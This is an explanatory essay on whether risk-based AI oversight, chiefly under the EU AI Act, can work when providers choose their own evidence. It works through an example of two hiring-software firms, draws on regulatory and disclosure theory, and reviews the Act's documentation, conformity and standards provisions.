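# Does risk-based AI oversight work without standardized evidence?

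## What risk-based oversight needs to know about an AI system

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for products or activities that could do more harm, often by sorting them into risk tiers. The legal scholar Ebers (2024) calls it the dominant global strategy for regulating artificial intelligence, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the first comprehensive law of this kind. Such laws tend to specify what a developer must achieve but leave open how the developer shows it, so overseers receive evidence in many forms.

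Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, each sell software that ranks job applications, and each tells the same authority that its product is acceptably safe. Alder sends one page of benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of test cases. Birch sends a 200-page report on how it built the software, what could go wrong and how its staff tested it. Both are evidence inputs, meaning anything an overseer receives as grounds for a judgment, such as test results, documents, signed statements, audit reports or incident reports. Can the authority treat the two companies consistently, as it must, when each has chosen its own evidence?

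### How strict, and how specific

In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s. Policymakers there thought too much regulation was holding industry back, and they wanted regulators to spend their limited time and money where the need was greatest. Beyond that aim, Fry finds no agreed definition. European meat inspectors look for bacteria such as Salmonella, while Australia's financial regulator expects managers to identify their own risks, with further layers of review above them. Even in meat safety, where a laboratory can test for the hazard, countries under the same EU rules measure and evaluate risk quite differently.

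Principles-based regulation concerns how specific the rules are. Lawmakers state a broad aim, such as adequate robustness, and leave the firm to decide how to meet it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most capable AI models, uses driving to illustrate the difference between rules and principles. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers set its content in advance and the police can check compliance almost mechanically. An instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. The driver decides on the road what is reasonable, and the police judge each case. A measured speed is enough to show whether a driver broke the limit, but a driver accused of unreasonable speed might cite the weather, the traffic, good brakes or thirty years without an accident.

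Some rules leave the evidence unspecified too. One possible AI rule in the same paper would require developers to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release, but would not specify which test to use.

The AI Act is largely both risk-based and principles-based. A system's risk tier determines who has duties, and many of the duties use broad terms such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. They fall mainly on the provider, the Act's word for whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, it said providers could follow technical standards or develop their own solutions from "general engineering or scientific knowledge". Britain relies more heavily on principles. *United Kingdom*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists five non-binding principles, covering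 safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, which existing regulators interpret within their own fields. Britain still had no general AI statute in September 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In December, ministers wanted international agreement before writing one, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported.

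Legislators left so much open partly because AI was changing quickly. A test method written into a 2021 law would have predated ChatGPT, and the Commission wanted providers to be able to keep up with the state of the art. The UK government warned in its 2023 white paper that a rigid approach could stifle innovation, and it again stressed the speed of development in its later response to consultation.

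AI has too many uses for one test to suit them all. The harm from an error can range from an evening wasted on a bad film recommendation to a death in robot-assisted surgery. To account for this, the EU bases a system's risk tier on its purpose, while Britain leaves the detail to each sector's regulator.

Cost was another concern, especially for small firms. The Commission compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI systems, regardless of risk. It chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for others, reasoning that this would keep compliance costs to a minimum. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, provides for extending several concessions that small companies already had to somewhat larger ones.

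Financial regulators had made much the same case earlier. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, recounts how the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, defended its move towards principles. It argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms from mis-selling financial products. Broad aims, it said, would last longer in a changing market, be easier for small firms to understand, and give companies less reason to obey the letter of a rule while evading its spirit. Critics answered that firms could not predict what the regulator would accept, and that some would get away with doing the minimum. Yet the authority kept a handbook of several thousand pages alongside its eleven principles, and Black thinks a good regime needs both detailed rules and principles. The practical choice is then how much to fix in detailed rules, and at which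 points.

### One judgment from start to finish

Fry uses a list by the scholars Black and Baldwin of what any risk-based regulator must do: decide who or what is at risk, how much risk to tolerate, how to assess it, how to categorise it, and what resources each category gets. Lawmakers and agencies do much of this once, when they design the regime. Judging a single product then takes six steps.

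The authority first uses product descriptions, version records and manuals to establish which version of Alder's software is on sale and what customers are meant to do with it. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a system's "intended purpose" is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The authority therefore starts from the provider's own account, though an official can compare the manual with the advertisements.

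The authority next needs to know the system's risk tier. The Act has four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of high risk, so Alder and Birch both belong in that tier. Legally, risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be, but the authority needs evidence of what Alder's product is used for, not a calculation of either figure, to place it in a tier. Fry objects to sorting systems this way because nobody may know what harms a new AI system could cause or how likely they are, and the word "risk" suggests a calculation that nobody has done.

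For general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, the Act instead first checks whether training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *From Principles to Rules* describes computing power as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A tier can therefore depend on a fully standardized number that is only loosely related to harm.

The third step is to state what the company must show. "Accurate and robust" is too vague for any evidence to refute. For hiring software, a usable claim might be that qualified women reach the shortlist about as often as equally qualified men, on the kind of applications that customers actually receive. Writing such a claim requires evidence about who applies, for what jobs, and how a wrong ranking would harm them.

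Now the authority weighs the evidence, and the two files have to bear on the claim. It needs test results, details of the test data and any outside audits. Birch's report might take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose that the two products are in fact the same software, and that both companies tried it on the same 400 past applicants:

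| | Applicants | Qualified | Shortlisted | Qualified and shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Women | 200 | 50 | 50 | 45 |

Alder reports that 100 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women reached the shortlist, so women succeeded at half the rate of men. Birch reports that the software missed 10 of 100 qualified men and 5 of 50 qualified women, which is 10 percent of each group. Both reports are honest, but an authority with only one figure from each company could easily fail Alder and pass Birch.

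Regulators have not settled which figure to ask for. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) observes that they increasingly depend on evaluation while saying little about how to do it. The AI Act calls for "standardised protocols" in testing some general-purpose models, but gives little guidance on what those should contain. There is also no agreed way to decide when requiring a test is worth the burden. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) warns that without one, regulators fall back on their own values and may ask for too little or too much.

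The fifth step is the decision to accept, refuse, or accept with conditions. The overseer needs a threshold for this decision and a record of earlier ones so that it can treat similar cases alike. The company often decides first. The Commission's 2021 design left most stand-alone high-risk systems to the provider's internal checks, with strong enforcement after sale, partly because expertise in auditing AI was still new.

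The last step, monitoring, relies on usage records, complaints and incident reports. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to health, property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination by Alder's software could therefore be a serious incident. If Alder later changes the software in a way that its original assessment did not foresee, and the change affects compliance or the intended purpose, the software must be judged again.

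### What "standardized" can mean

A regime can standardize some aspects of evidence and leave others open. The five aspects are the format, the required content, the test method, the pass threshold, and who verifies the evidence.

| Layer | What companies have in common | Example for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The layout of the report | Alder and Birch use the same headings in the same order |
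| Required content | The facts they must disclose | Both give separate results for men and women |
| Test method | The data, procedure and measure | Both run the same 400 applications and report missed candidates |
| Pass threshold | The result that is good enough | A gap of more than five percentage points fails |
| Who verifies | The kind of person or body that confirms the result | An accredited laboratory repeats both tests |

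A common test method would have solved the problem of the 400 applicants. Common headings alone would not have, because each company could still have put its preferred measure under "fairness". Much current work concerns the upper rows of the table. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), for instance, proposes a shared way to present AI test results. It flags blank fields, missing settings that a reader would need to repeat a test, and differences in set-up between two scores, and it shows whether the developer or an outsider produced a score. A developer could provide all of this information and still choose an easy test.

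### When oversight works and when it collapses

Whether any of these layers is necessary depends on what oversight has to accomplish. There are four tests of working oversight:

- Sorting: like systems get like verdicts. Alder and Birch, with identical software, both pass or both fail.
- Comparison: an overseer can rank two reports. With staff for a single inspection, the authority can tell which product is likelier to shut out qualified women.
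- Checking: somebody can find out a false claim. An outside engineer repeats Birch's test and discovers that the real miss rate for women is 30 percent.
- Enforcement: the authority can act on a failing. It can name the duty that Birch has broken and order the software off the market.

Oversight has collapsed if it fails all or most of these tests. If it is merely slower, more expensive or less consistent than it would be with common evidence, it is inefficient, which is a less serious problem. For example, the regime still works, though inefficiently, if the authority spends three months reconciling the two files when a week would have been enough, but then reaches sound verdicts on both.

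The line between working and failing oversight is a matter of degree, but evidence can help locate it. Sorting has failed when the form of a company's evidence predicts the verdict better than its product's risk does. Researchers can look for this by giving several reviewers files on the same system. For comparison, they can see whether reviewers with enough time and access agree on which of two products is riskier. Signs that checking has failed include false statements that outsiders uncover and tests that nobody outside the company could have repeated. Enforcement has failed if an authority knows of a serious fault but has no clear breach to act on.

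A regime can also do well on one test and badly on another. If every company signed the same sentence declaring its product safe, the authority could process the declarations quickly but couldn't check whether any of them were true.

### Three instruments

Conformity assessment is how a provider shows, alone or through an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. In the EU, that body is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. Providers can rely on a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the EU cites in its Official Journal. If a product follows one, it has a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes it meets the requirements the standard covers. The AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems before sale,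 but legislators have postponed this requirement to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems inside other products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists the wish to have standards ready first as one reason for the delay.

A model card is a developer's description of a model's uses, data, test results and limits. A system card is longer and covers a released AI system, including its safeguards and safety tests. *From Principles to Rules* mentions both as ways a law could make developers disclose information. Unless the law also specifies the tests and the level of detail, the developer chooses both.

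A software attestation is a signed statement that a product or process meets stated requirements. It can come from an outside assessor or from the maker, in which case it is called a self-attestation. The maker may also supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the software's components that buyers can check for known flaws. The US government drew up a common attestation form for its software suppliers, so there is a record of what happened when a large buyer standardized the statement and left much of the proof to the maker.

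## What theory predicts when firms choose their own evidence

Scholars of regulation have identified conditions under which an authority can safely let firms decide how to meet a public aim. Most concern people and institutions: trust, skill, and the will to act. Economists and statisticians add that whoever reads a firm's evidence must know what else the firm could have shown but didn't.

### Conditions for flexibility

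Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and a government can regulate at each stage. It can require firms to plan how they will control a harm, prescribe the technology they use, or limit the harm they produce. Prescribing technology works if firms resemble one another and their methods stay stable. Limiting harm works if the government can measure it cheaply. The case for requiring plans is strongest when firms differ and the harm is hard to measure, because firms then know far more about their own operations than any official could.

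AI developers seem to fit that last description. Their products vary, their methods change within months, and outsiders can't easily detect an unfair shortlist. But a regulator that can't measure the harm also can't easily tell whether a firm's plan worked, so flexibility looks most attractive where evidence is hardest to check. Coglianese and Lazer accept that firms probably won't carry out costly plans unless the regulator finds a way to make them take the public goal seriously. Massachusetts, for example, required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to follow them. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such strategies can help but are too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection.

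The best-known planning rules, those for food safety, give companies less freedom than the word "flexible" suggests. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals bacteria. Since 1996 the government has required meat and poultry processors to list the hazards at every stage of production, identify the points where they can control each one, set a limit for each point, and record their checks. The company chooses the limits and procedures, but inspectors can read all the records and take their own samples. The government therefore standardizes the required content and keeps the power to verify, but leaves most of the test method and the pass threshold to the company.

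Black argues that principles-based regulation requires the regulator and the firm to trust each other and talk often. The firm must want to do more than the minimum, the regulator must explain its goals clearly and enforce them predictably, and nobody can be too quick to sue. Black calls trust the ultimate paradox because broad principles can help build it but hardly work without it.

Principles are also hard to enforce well. If a regulator punishes every wrong guess about what a principle means, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, but if it never punishes anyone, the principles lose credibility. Black's example of success is a 2005 case against Citigroup, which shows that a broad duty can support a penalty, at least when the damage is visible to everyone. Citigroup's London traders sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and bought €3.8 billion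 back at lower prices, disrupting several markets. No specific rule prohibited this, so the Financial Services Authority relied on two broad principles to fine the bank £4 million and recover its profit of nearly £10 million.

Letting firms choose their own evidence may also produce less variety than supporters hope. Firms that don't know what a regulator will accept tend to be cautious, and Black describes consultants selling similar compliance systems to one firm after another. Even without a legal standard, firms could converge on whatever evidence has satisfied officials before, which may not be the most informative.

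Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, put more of the burden on the regulator, which should respond to firms' attitudes, its own political and institutional setting, the way its tools interact, its own results, and change. A risk score can't capture all of this. They imagine two companies, Millco with 80 units of risk and Scatterco with 90. Spending £5,000 on supervision would cut Millco's risk to 20 but Scatterco's only to 70. A regulator that always goes to the riskiest firm would choose Scatterco and get a third of the reduction for the same money. Even with perfectly comparable evidence about risk, it would still need to know how each firm responds to pressure.

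The same article describes how the Financial Services Authority required firms to show that they treated customers fairly, which included selling them suitable investments. Some firms chose to submit customer satisfaction surveys. The authority objected that investments are hard to understand, so a customer could be delighted with bad advice. Even an honest survey could therefore fail to show that an investment was suitable. But the firms saw no difference between suitability and satisfaction, since they judged success by whether the customer would come back.

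Regulators also cannot rely on experienced staff to see through such material. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators compared old assessments with later events and found that supervisors had routinely overrated firms' management and controls by about 30 percent. Firms' own risk models, including those of banks, can make the underlying judgments even harder to see.

*From Principles to Rules* applies this tradition to the most capable AI models. It recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. Rules should become more specific over time, at a different pace for each requirement. The reason is that nobody can draft a good rule before knowing what adequate behaviour looks like.

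The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators lack expertise and information but are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. Anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

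Black's regime requires trust, whereas this one assumes conflicting interests and relies on close oversight. Such oversight depends heavily on the regulator's ability to judge adequacy. A regulator short of information has to judge largely from what the company supplies, and if the company also selects that material, even competent staff may be unable to judge adequacy.

### Why firms might disclose everything anyway

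According to the unravelling result in economics, selective disclosure should correct itself. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions sellers reveal their quality without a law requiring it, because buyers treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five companies sell hiring software that wrongly rejects 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent of qualified women. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it or keep quiet, but it can't lie. If all five keep quiet, the authority expects the average, 6 percent, so the companies at 2 and 4 percent gain by publishing. The remaining three average 8 percent, which gives the company at 6 percent a reason to publish. The last two average 9 percent, so the company at 8 percent publishes too. The authority can then work out that the silent company is at 10 percent.

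The argument holds only if the authority can verify what companies claim. Everyone must also know which figure a company could have published and which end of the range is good, and readers must assume the worst about any company that stays quiet. Publishing must cost little, and readers must know that the company has the figure. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some companies with bad news can stay silent if readers can't tell whether they are hiding the figure or don't have it.

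Letting firms choose their own evidence damages the known scale most. The company at 10 percent could instead report, truthfully, that its software agrees with human recruiters 95 percent of the time. Because it would have published something, the authority would have no particular reason to notice the missing rejection rate unless it expected one, whereas a common form would show the omission as a blank.

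Tests that firms design themselves can also weaken verification, because an outsider may not have the data to repeat them. The authority could treat every unfamiliar report as bad news, but it would then turn away good companies that had honestly chosen another measure, along with those that had never run the missing test. A list of required facts makes reports comparable again, but somebody still has to verify the facts.

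### How much one true pass is worth

Even an authority that can verify every statement may learn very little. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and a test passes 10 percent of dangerous systems and 90 percent of safe ones. If every company takes this one test, 10 dangerous and 810 safe systems pass. A system that passes then has a 10 in 820 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.2 percent, down from 10 percent before the test.

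Now let each company run several independent tests of the same quality and report a single pass. With five tests, a dangerous system has a 41 percent chance of passing at least one, which is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>. A safe system is almost certain to. For *k* tests, the chance that a system with a reported pass is dangerous is:

0.1 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.1<sup>*k*</sup>)]

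| Tests run | Dangerous systems with a pass to report | Safe systems with a pass to report | Chance of danger after a reported pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 41 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 88 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 8.9% |

(The numbers of systems are rounded.)

These reports are all true, but after twenty tests, a reported pass should lower the authority's estimate of the danger only from 10 percent to 8.9 percent. If the authority believes the pass came from one fixed test, it will underestimate the danger about sevenfold.

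This example assumes that the tests are independent, but real tests seldom are. Several tests of one system may miss the same flaw, so a dangerous system that passes one will tend to pass the rest. Selection would then matter less. If the tests always gave the same result, the chance of danger would stay at 1.2 percent however many the company ran.

Suppose instead that companies disclose every test and its result. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9, and each pass divides them by nine while each failure multiplies them by nine. A system that passed all five tests has about one chance in 530,000 of being dangerous. With three passes the chance is 1.2 percent, with two it is 50 percent, and with only one it is 98.8 percent. If the company with one pass had reported only that result, an authority would have put the risk at 4.4 percent if it knew there had been five tests, and at 1.2 percent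 if it did not.

So the authority can correct for selection without making everyone take the same test, if it has the complete list of tests, their results, and some idea of how often dangerous and safe systems pass each one. Common tests make the last requirement easier to meet, because learning a test's error rates means trying it on many systems, and no one will have done that for a test one company has just invented.

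A complete list is also hard to verify. A company that ran twenty tests can say it ran one, and there may be no trace of the others. Companies could register each test before running it, or an outside laboratory could keep a log of the tests. Otherwise the authority has to trust the company's claim that it listed every test, which is the most informative claim in the report.

### Making a bad application unprofitable

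So far the companies have applied whatever the quality of their systems. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, a paper from 2022, the statistician Stephen Bates and colleagues consider who will bother to apply. Their main example is drug approval. A company pays *C* to run a trial and earns *R* if the regulator approves the drug. An ineffective drug passes with probability α. A company that knows its drug is useless can therefore expect to make α*R* − *C*, and it will stay away only if:

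α ≤ *C* ÷ *R*

Suppose a trial costs $10 million and 5 percent of useless drugs pass. If approval is worth $100 million, an applicant with a useless drug loses $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same applicant gains $40 million on average, so the usual statistical threshold would attract bad applications.

Bates and colleagues also let the regulator vary the reward with the strength of the evidence, for instance by opening a larger market to a drug with better results. The general condition is then that an applicant with a bad product should not expect to receive more than the trial costs:

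E[reward | bad product] ≤ *C*

Dividing the reward by *C* gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 when the product is bad.

AI tests can be much cheaper than drug trials. If one test costs $20,000 and access to the market is worth $20 million, a company with a dangerous system will skip the test only if its chance of passing is 0.1 percent or less. The test in the earlier example passes 10 percent of dangerous systems, a hundred times that threshold. Five attempts would raise the chance of at least one pass to 41 percent for an additional $80,000.

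An authority can't set α if it doesn't know what the test was or how many times the company tried. It can still make applying with a bad product less profitable, by charging for each application or by fining companies whose products later prove dangerous. The model assumes that applicants know their product is bad and care only about profit. It applies less well to developers who don't know whether their product is bad, and they may be common in AI.

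### The case against one test for all

Requiring every firm to take the same test would end this kind of selection, but it would have drawbacks. Uniform requirements are too strict for some firms and too lenient for others, as Coglianese and Lazer argue, and a prescribed technology gives firms little reason to look for a better one. A uniform test can fail in the same way. If Alder's customers recruit nurses and Birch's recruit bricklayers, a common set of 400 applications for office jobs could miss the faults that matter to either. Each company probably knows which applications cause trouble, and a uniform test would not use that knowledge.

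Precise measures also encourage evasion. Black's example is a rule that a broker must carry out every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. Some customers would do better if the broker took longer, and a broker who finds the rule inconvenient can avoid it by bundling small orders into large ones. Black also cites research on British hospitals that manipulated their results to meet government targets.

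AI developers can train a system to do well on a test that they know in advance. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that this training gets half of all dangerous systems through the fixed test instead of a tenth, while safe systems pass at the same rate as before. The chance that a system that passes is dangerous then rises from 1.2 to 5.8 percent. If more than about 37 percent of dangerous systems can pass the fixed test, the authority learns less from a pass than from one favourable result picked from five unfamiliar tests.

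Officials can also develop what Black and Baldwin call "model myopia", in which they grow attached to an established list of risk indicators and stop looking beyond it. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators assumed that packaging loans into tradable securities spread the risk and made the system safer, when it was concentrating risk. A common form built on that assumption would have consistently collected the wrong facts. A British government review had recommended keeping a small share of inspections random, partly to check the risk model itself.

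Black (2010) writes in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* that the financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, but that detailed rules did not do much better.

Most of these objections concern a common test method or pass threshold. A duty to list every test and result would leave companies free to design their own tests, though it could discourage them from testing at all, since they would have to disclose any bad results. Black and Baldwin describe something similar in Australia, where one financial regulator supervised firms intensively but avoided formal penalties, and another relied more on deterrence. A local lawyer joked that firms gave information to the first regulator but called their lawyers when the second asked for it. The theory therefore favours a complete record over a single compulsory test, provided that honest failures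 don't automatically bring punishment.

### Predictions for the four tests

The theory predicts that reviewers will sort the same system differently when they receive different evidence about it. Requiring the same content in every file should bring their verdicts closer together, while requiring only common headings should do little. If reviewers regularly agree despite receiving different evidence, the problem is smaller than the calculation suggests. Black's account of consultants and cautious firms predicts instead that files will come to resemble one another without a mandate.

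Companies should be hardest to compare where disclosure is voluntary. They should mostly report measures that make them look good, with little overlap between companies. When a form becomes compulsory, companies should leave some fields blank and disclose poor results that none of them had volunteered. Evidence that companies had already been publishing bad results about as often as they do under compulsion would count against the theory. Where every company uses the same well-known test, scores on it should rise faster than scores on tests that developers haven't seen.

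A common form should do little by itself to help anyone check companies' claims. False claims should come to light when an outsider repeats a test, sees the full log or investigates an accident. This should happen more often where the law gives someone the power to do these things. If a regime that only required companies to sign a uniform statement caught many false statements before any harm occurred, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

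Theory predicts that authorities will rarely enforce broad duties, and will do so mostly in cases like Citigroup's, where the harm is already obvious. It also predicts that they will find it easier to punish a missing document or a proven lie than evidence that is too weak, and that under pressure they will start to write more detailed rules. An authority that regularly penalized firms for inadequate evidence, before anyone had been hurt and without a detailed rule to point to, would show that it can enforce a principle without first standardizing the evidence.

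## What the EU AI Act asks high-risk providers to prove

In theory, a complete record of tests is better than a single compulsory test, and the AI Act as written comes close to requiring such a record. Its high-risk duties don't apply to hiring software until 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet study finished files. But the law already determines what Alder and Birch will have to produce and who can see it. The amended text, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a provider's duties from classification to monitoring after sale.

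### Classifying the software

Alder begins by classifying its own product. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A company can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs to a common layout. Alder can't claim this exemption because software that profiles people doesn't qualify, and scoring applicants on how well they would do a job is profiling.

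A company that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The original Act would have required the entry to include a short summary of the reasons, but the EU removed that requirement in its 2026 amendments. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but competitors and campaigners who suspect a wrong classification will have less information to judge it by.

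### Fixed content, open tests

Alder must then meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 and run a quality management system under Article 17, meaning a set of written policies and procedures for developing, testing and monitoring its software. Of the five layers of standardization, the Act mainly fixes required content:

| Requirement | Content that the Act fixes | What the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|
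| Risk management (Article 9) | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights; measures against them; tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance | The metrics and thresholds, and how much remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| Data (Article 10) | The origin and preparation of the data, and a check for bias | How to measure bias, and what counts as "sufficiently representative" |
| Technical file (Article 11 and Annex IV) | A minimum list of contents | Layout, length and much of the detail |
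| Logs (Article 12) | Automatic records that help to identify risks and monitor the system | Which events to record, and in what format |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Limits, known risks, and accuracy with the metric used | Whether results for particular groups are "appropriate" to include |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Means for staff to understand, override and stop the system | How to show that staff would notice a bad ranking |
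| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | An "appropriate" level of each | The metric, the test and the level |
| Quality system (Article 17) | Thirteen subjects that the policies must cover | The procedures, in proportion to the company's size |

None of these articles contains a numerical pass threshold. There is also no common form for the technical file, with one exception. Smaller companies may submit a simplified file, and if they do, they must use a form that the Commission will design.

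The same 400 applications show how much discretion this leaves. Annex IV requires the technical file to give the system's accuracy for the groups on which customers will use it. If accuracy means the share of applicants the software sorts correctly, it is 90 percent for men (180 of 200) and 95 percent for women (190 of 200). By this measure the software works better for women, yet women reach the shortlist at half the rate of men, and the software misses 10 percent of qualified applicants of each sex. Alder could truthfully report only the accuracy figures, and an official would have to ask for either of the other comparisons. Annex IV also requires Alder to explain why its metrics suit the product, so the official can at least challenge that explanation.

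The Act is stricter about test records. Article 9 requires companies to choose metrics and thresholds before they test, and Annex IV requires test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A company that ran five tests must therefore include all five reports, not only the one for the test it passed. These rules come close to providing the complete list of tests an authority would need to correct for selective reporting. But the company keeps the list itself and doesn't have to file its test plan with anyone before it starts, so it could still destroy the reports of tests that went badly.

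### Who reads the file

Alder can assess its own software. Under Article 43, most systems on the Annex III list, including hiring software, go through the internal control procedure in Annex VI. Alder checks that its quality system meets Article 17, examines the technical file to see whether the software meets the other requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules, and registers the software in the EU database.

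The company must keep the technical file available to the authorities for ten years, but no outsider has to read it before sale. Customers receive the instructions, and the public can find them in the database along with the declaration. Anyone can therefore compare Alder's declared accuracy with Birch's, though the two companies may have chosen different metrics.

A national authority that asks for the file can also demand access to the training and test data. It can obtain the source code if it needs the code to assess the product and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can see the documents too, but under the 2026 amendments their requests go through the market surveillance authority, the regulator responsible for products already on sale. These powers to check a claim are substantial, but an authority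 must first have a reason to use them.

Biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces at a distance, can face an outside check before sale. If the provider hasn't fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications, a notified body must examine its quality system and technical file under Annex VII. The notified body can demand more evidence, run its own tests and, where necessary, get access to the model itself. A provider that has fully applied the standards may choose internal control instead, so standardizing the evidence can remove the outside check.

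After selling its software, Alder must collect information about how it performs and report any serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the worst cases. The original Act required the Commission to write a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. In 2026 legislators made the template voluntary so that companies could adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. Authorities will probably find it harder to compare complaints and error rates across companies.

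Paperwork failings are the easiest to punish. If Alder has no technical file, declaration or CE marking, an authority can point to a formal breach. To penalize a weak test, it must argue that the accuracy was not "appropriate" or the remaining risk not "acceptable". Article 82 partly eases this difficulty by letting authorities order corrective action against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. An authority that found a system missed 30 percent of qualified women might not need a numerical limit to act, although it would still have to justify its judgment.

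### How standards are meant to fill the gaps

Since 1985, EU product laws have typically stated essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two private bodies to write these standards, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology). Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards, interested parties comment, and national standards bodies vote. The Commission then decides whether to cite the result in the Official Journal. Citation creates the presumption of conformity.

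A good standard could fill many gaps in the table. The European Commission described its checklist for reviewing draft standards in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Under this checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. When about a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the AI drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

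Most of the planned standards describe processes, such as managing risk, governing data or assessing conformity. This is partly because Article 15 is the only article in the table that mainly concerns how well the finished product performs. The standards also have to serve many industries, and processes are easier to agree on than performance limits. A limit on how many suitable candidates hiring software may miss would be irrelevant to software that marks exams, and a committee that set one would be deciding how much unfairness the EU tolerates. Process standards share a weakness with Massachusetts's rules on toxic chemicals, because a company can follow a sound process and still sell a poor product.

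The first standard to reach the Official Journal, EN 18286, is also a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The consumer group ANEC, which helped to develop the standard, said in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it turns legal requirements into processes that can be checked. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

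The Commission found the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for Article 17 because it and the Act differ fundamentally on what risk is and what a management system is for. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Two companies could therefore hold similar-looking "risk management" certificates based on different definitions of risk.

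If Alder follows EN 18286, authorities will presume that its quality system meets the Article 17 requirements that the standard covers. The presumption doesn't extend to the software's accuracy or its treatment of women, which other standards in the suite address. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reported that the Commission announced the first citation on 19 October. None of the other standards in the suite had been cited by then.

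### What the delay proves

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to a timeline from the Council of the European Union, the new deadline is August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin, and delivery is projected for the second half of that year. That would have left companies little or no time to apply the standards before those duties began. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced emergency measures. A small drafting group would take over the six most delayed drafts and aim to finish them in the last quarter of 2026.

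A month later, the European Commission (2025) proposed to tie the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. Once it confirmed that adequate support existed, companies would have six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve for AI inside regulated products. The duties would begin no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Legislators kept those two dates but dropped the link to standards. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to begin.

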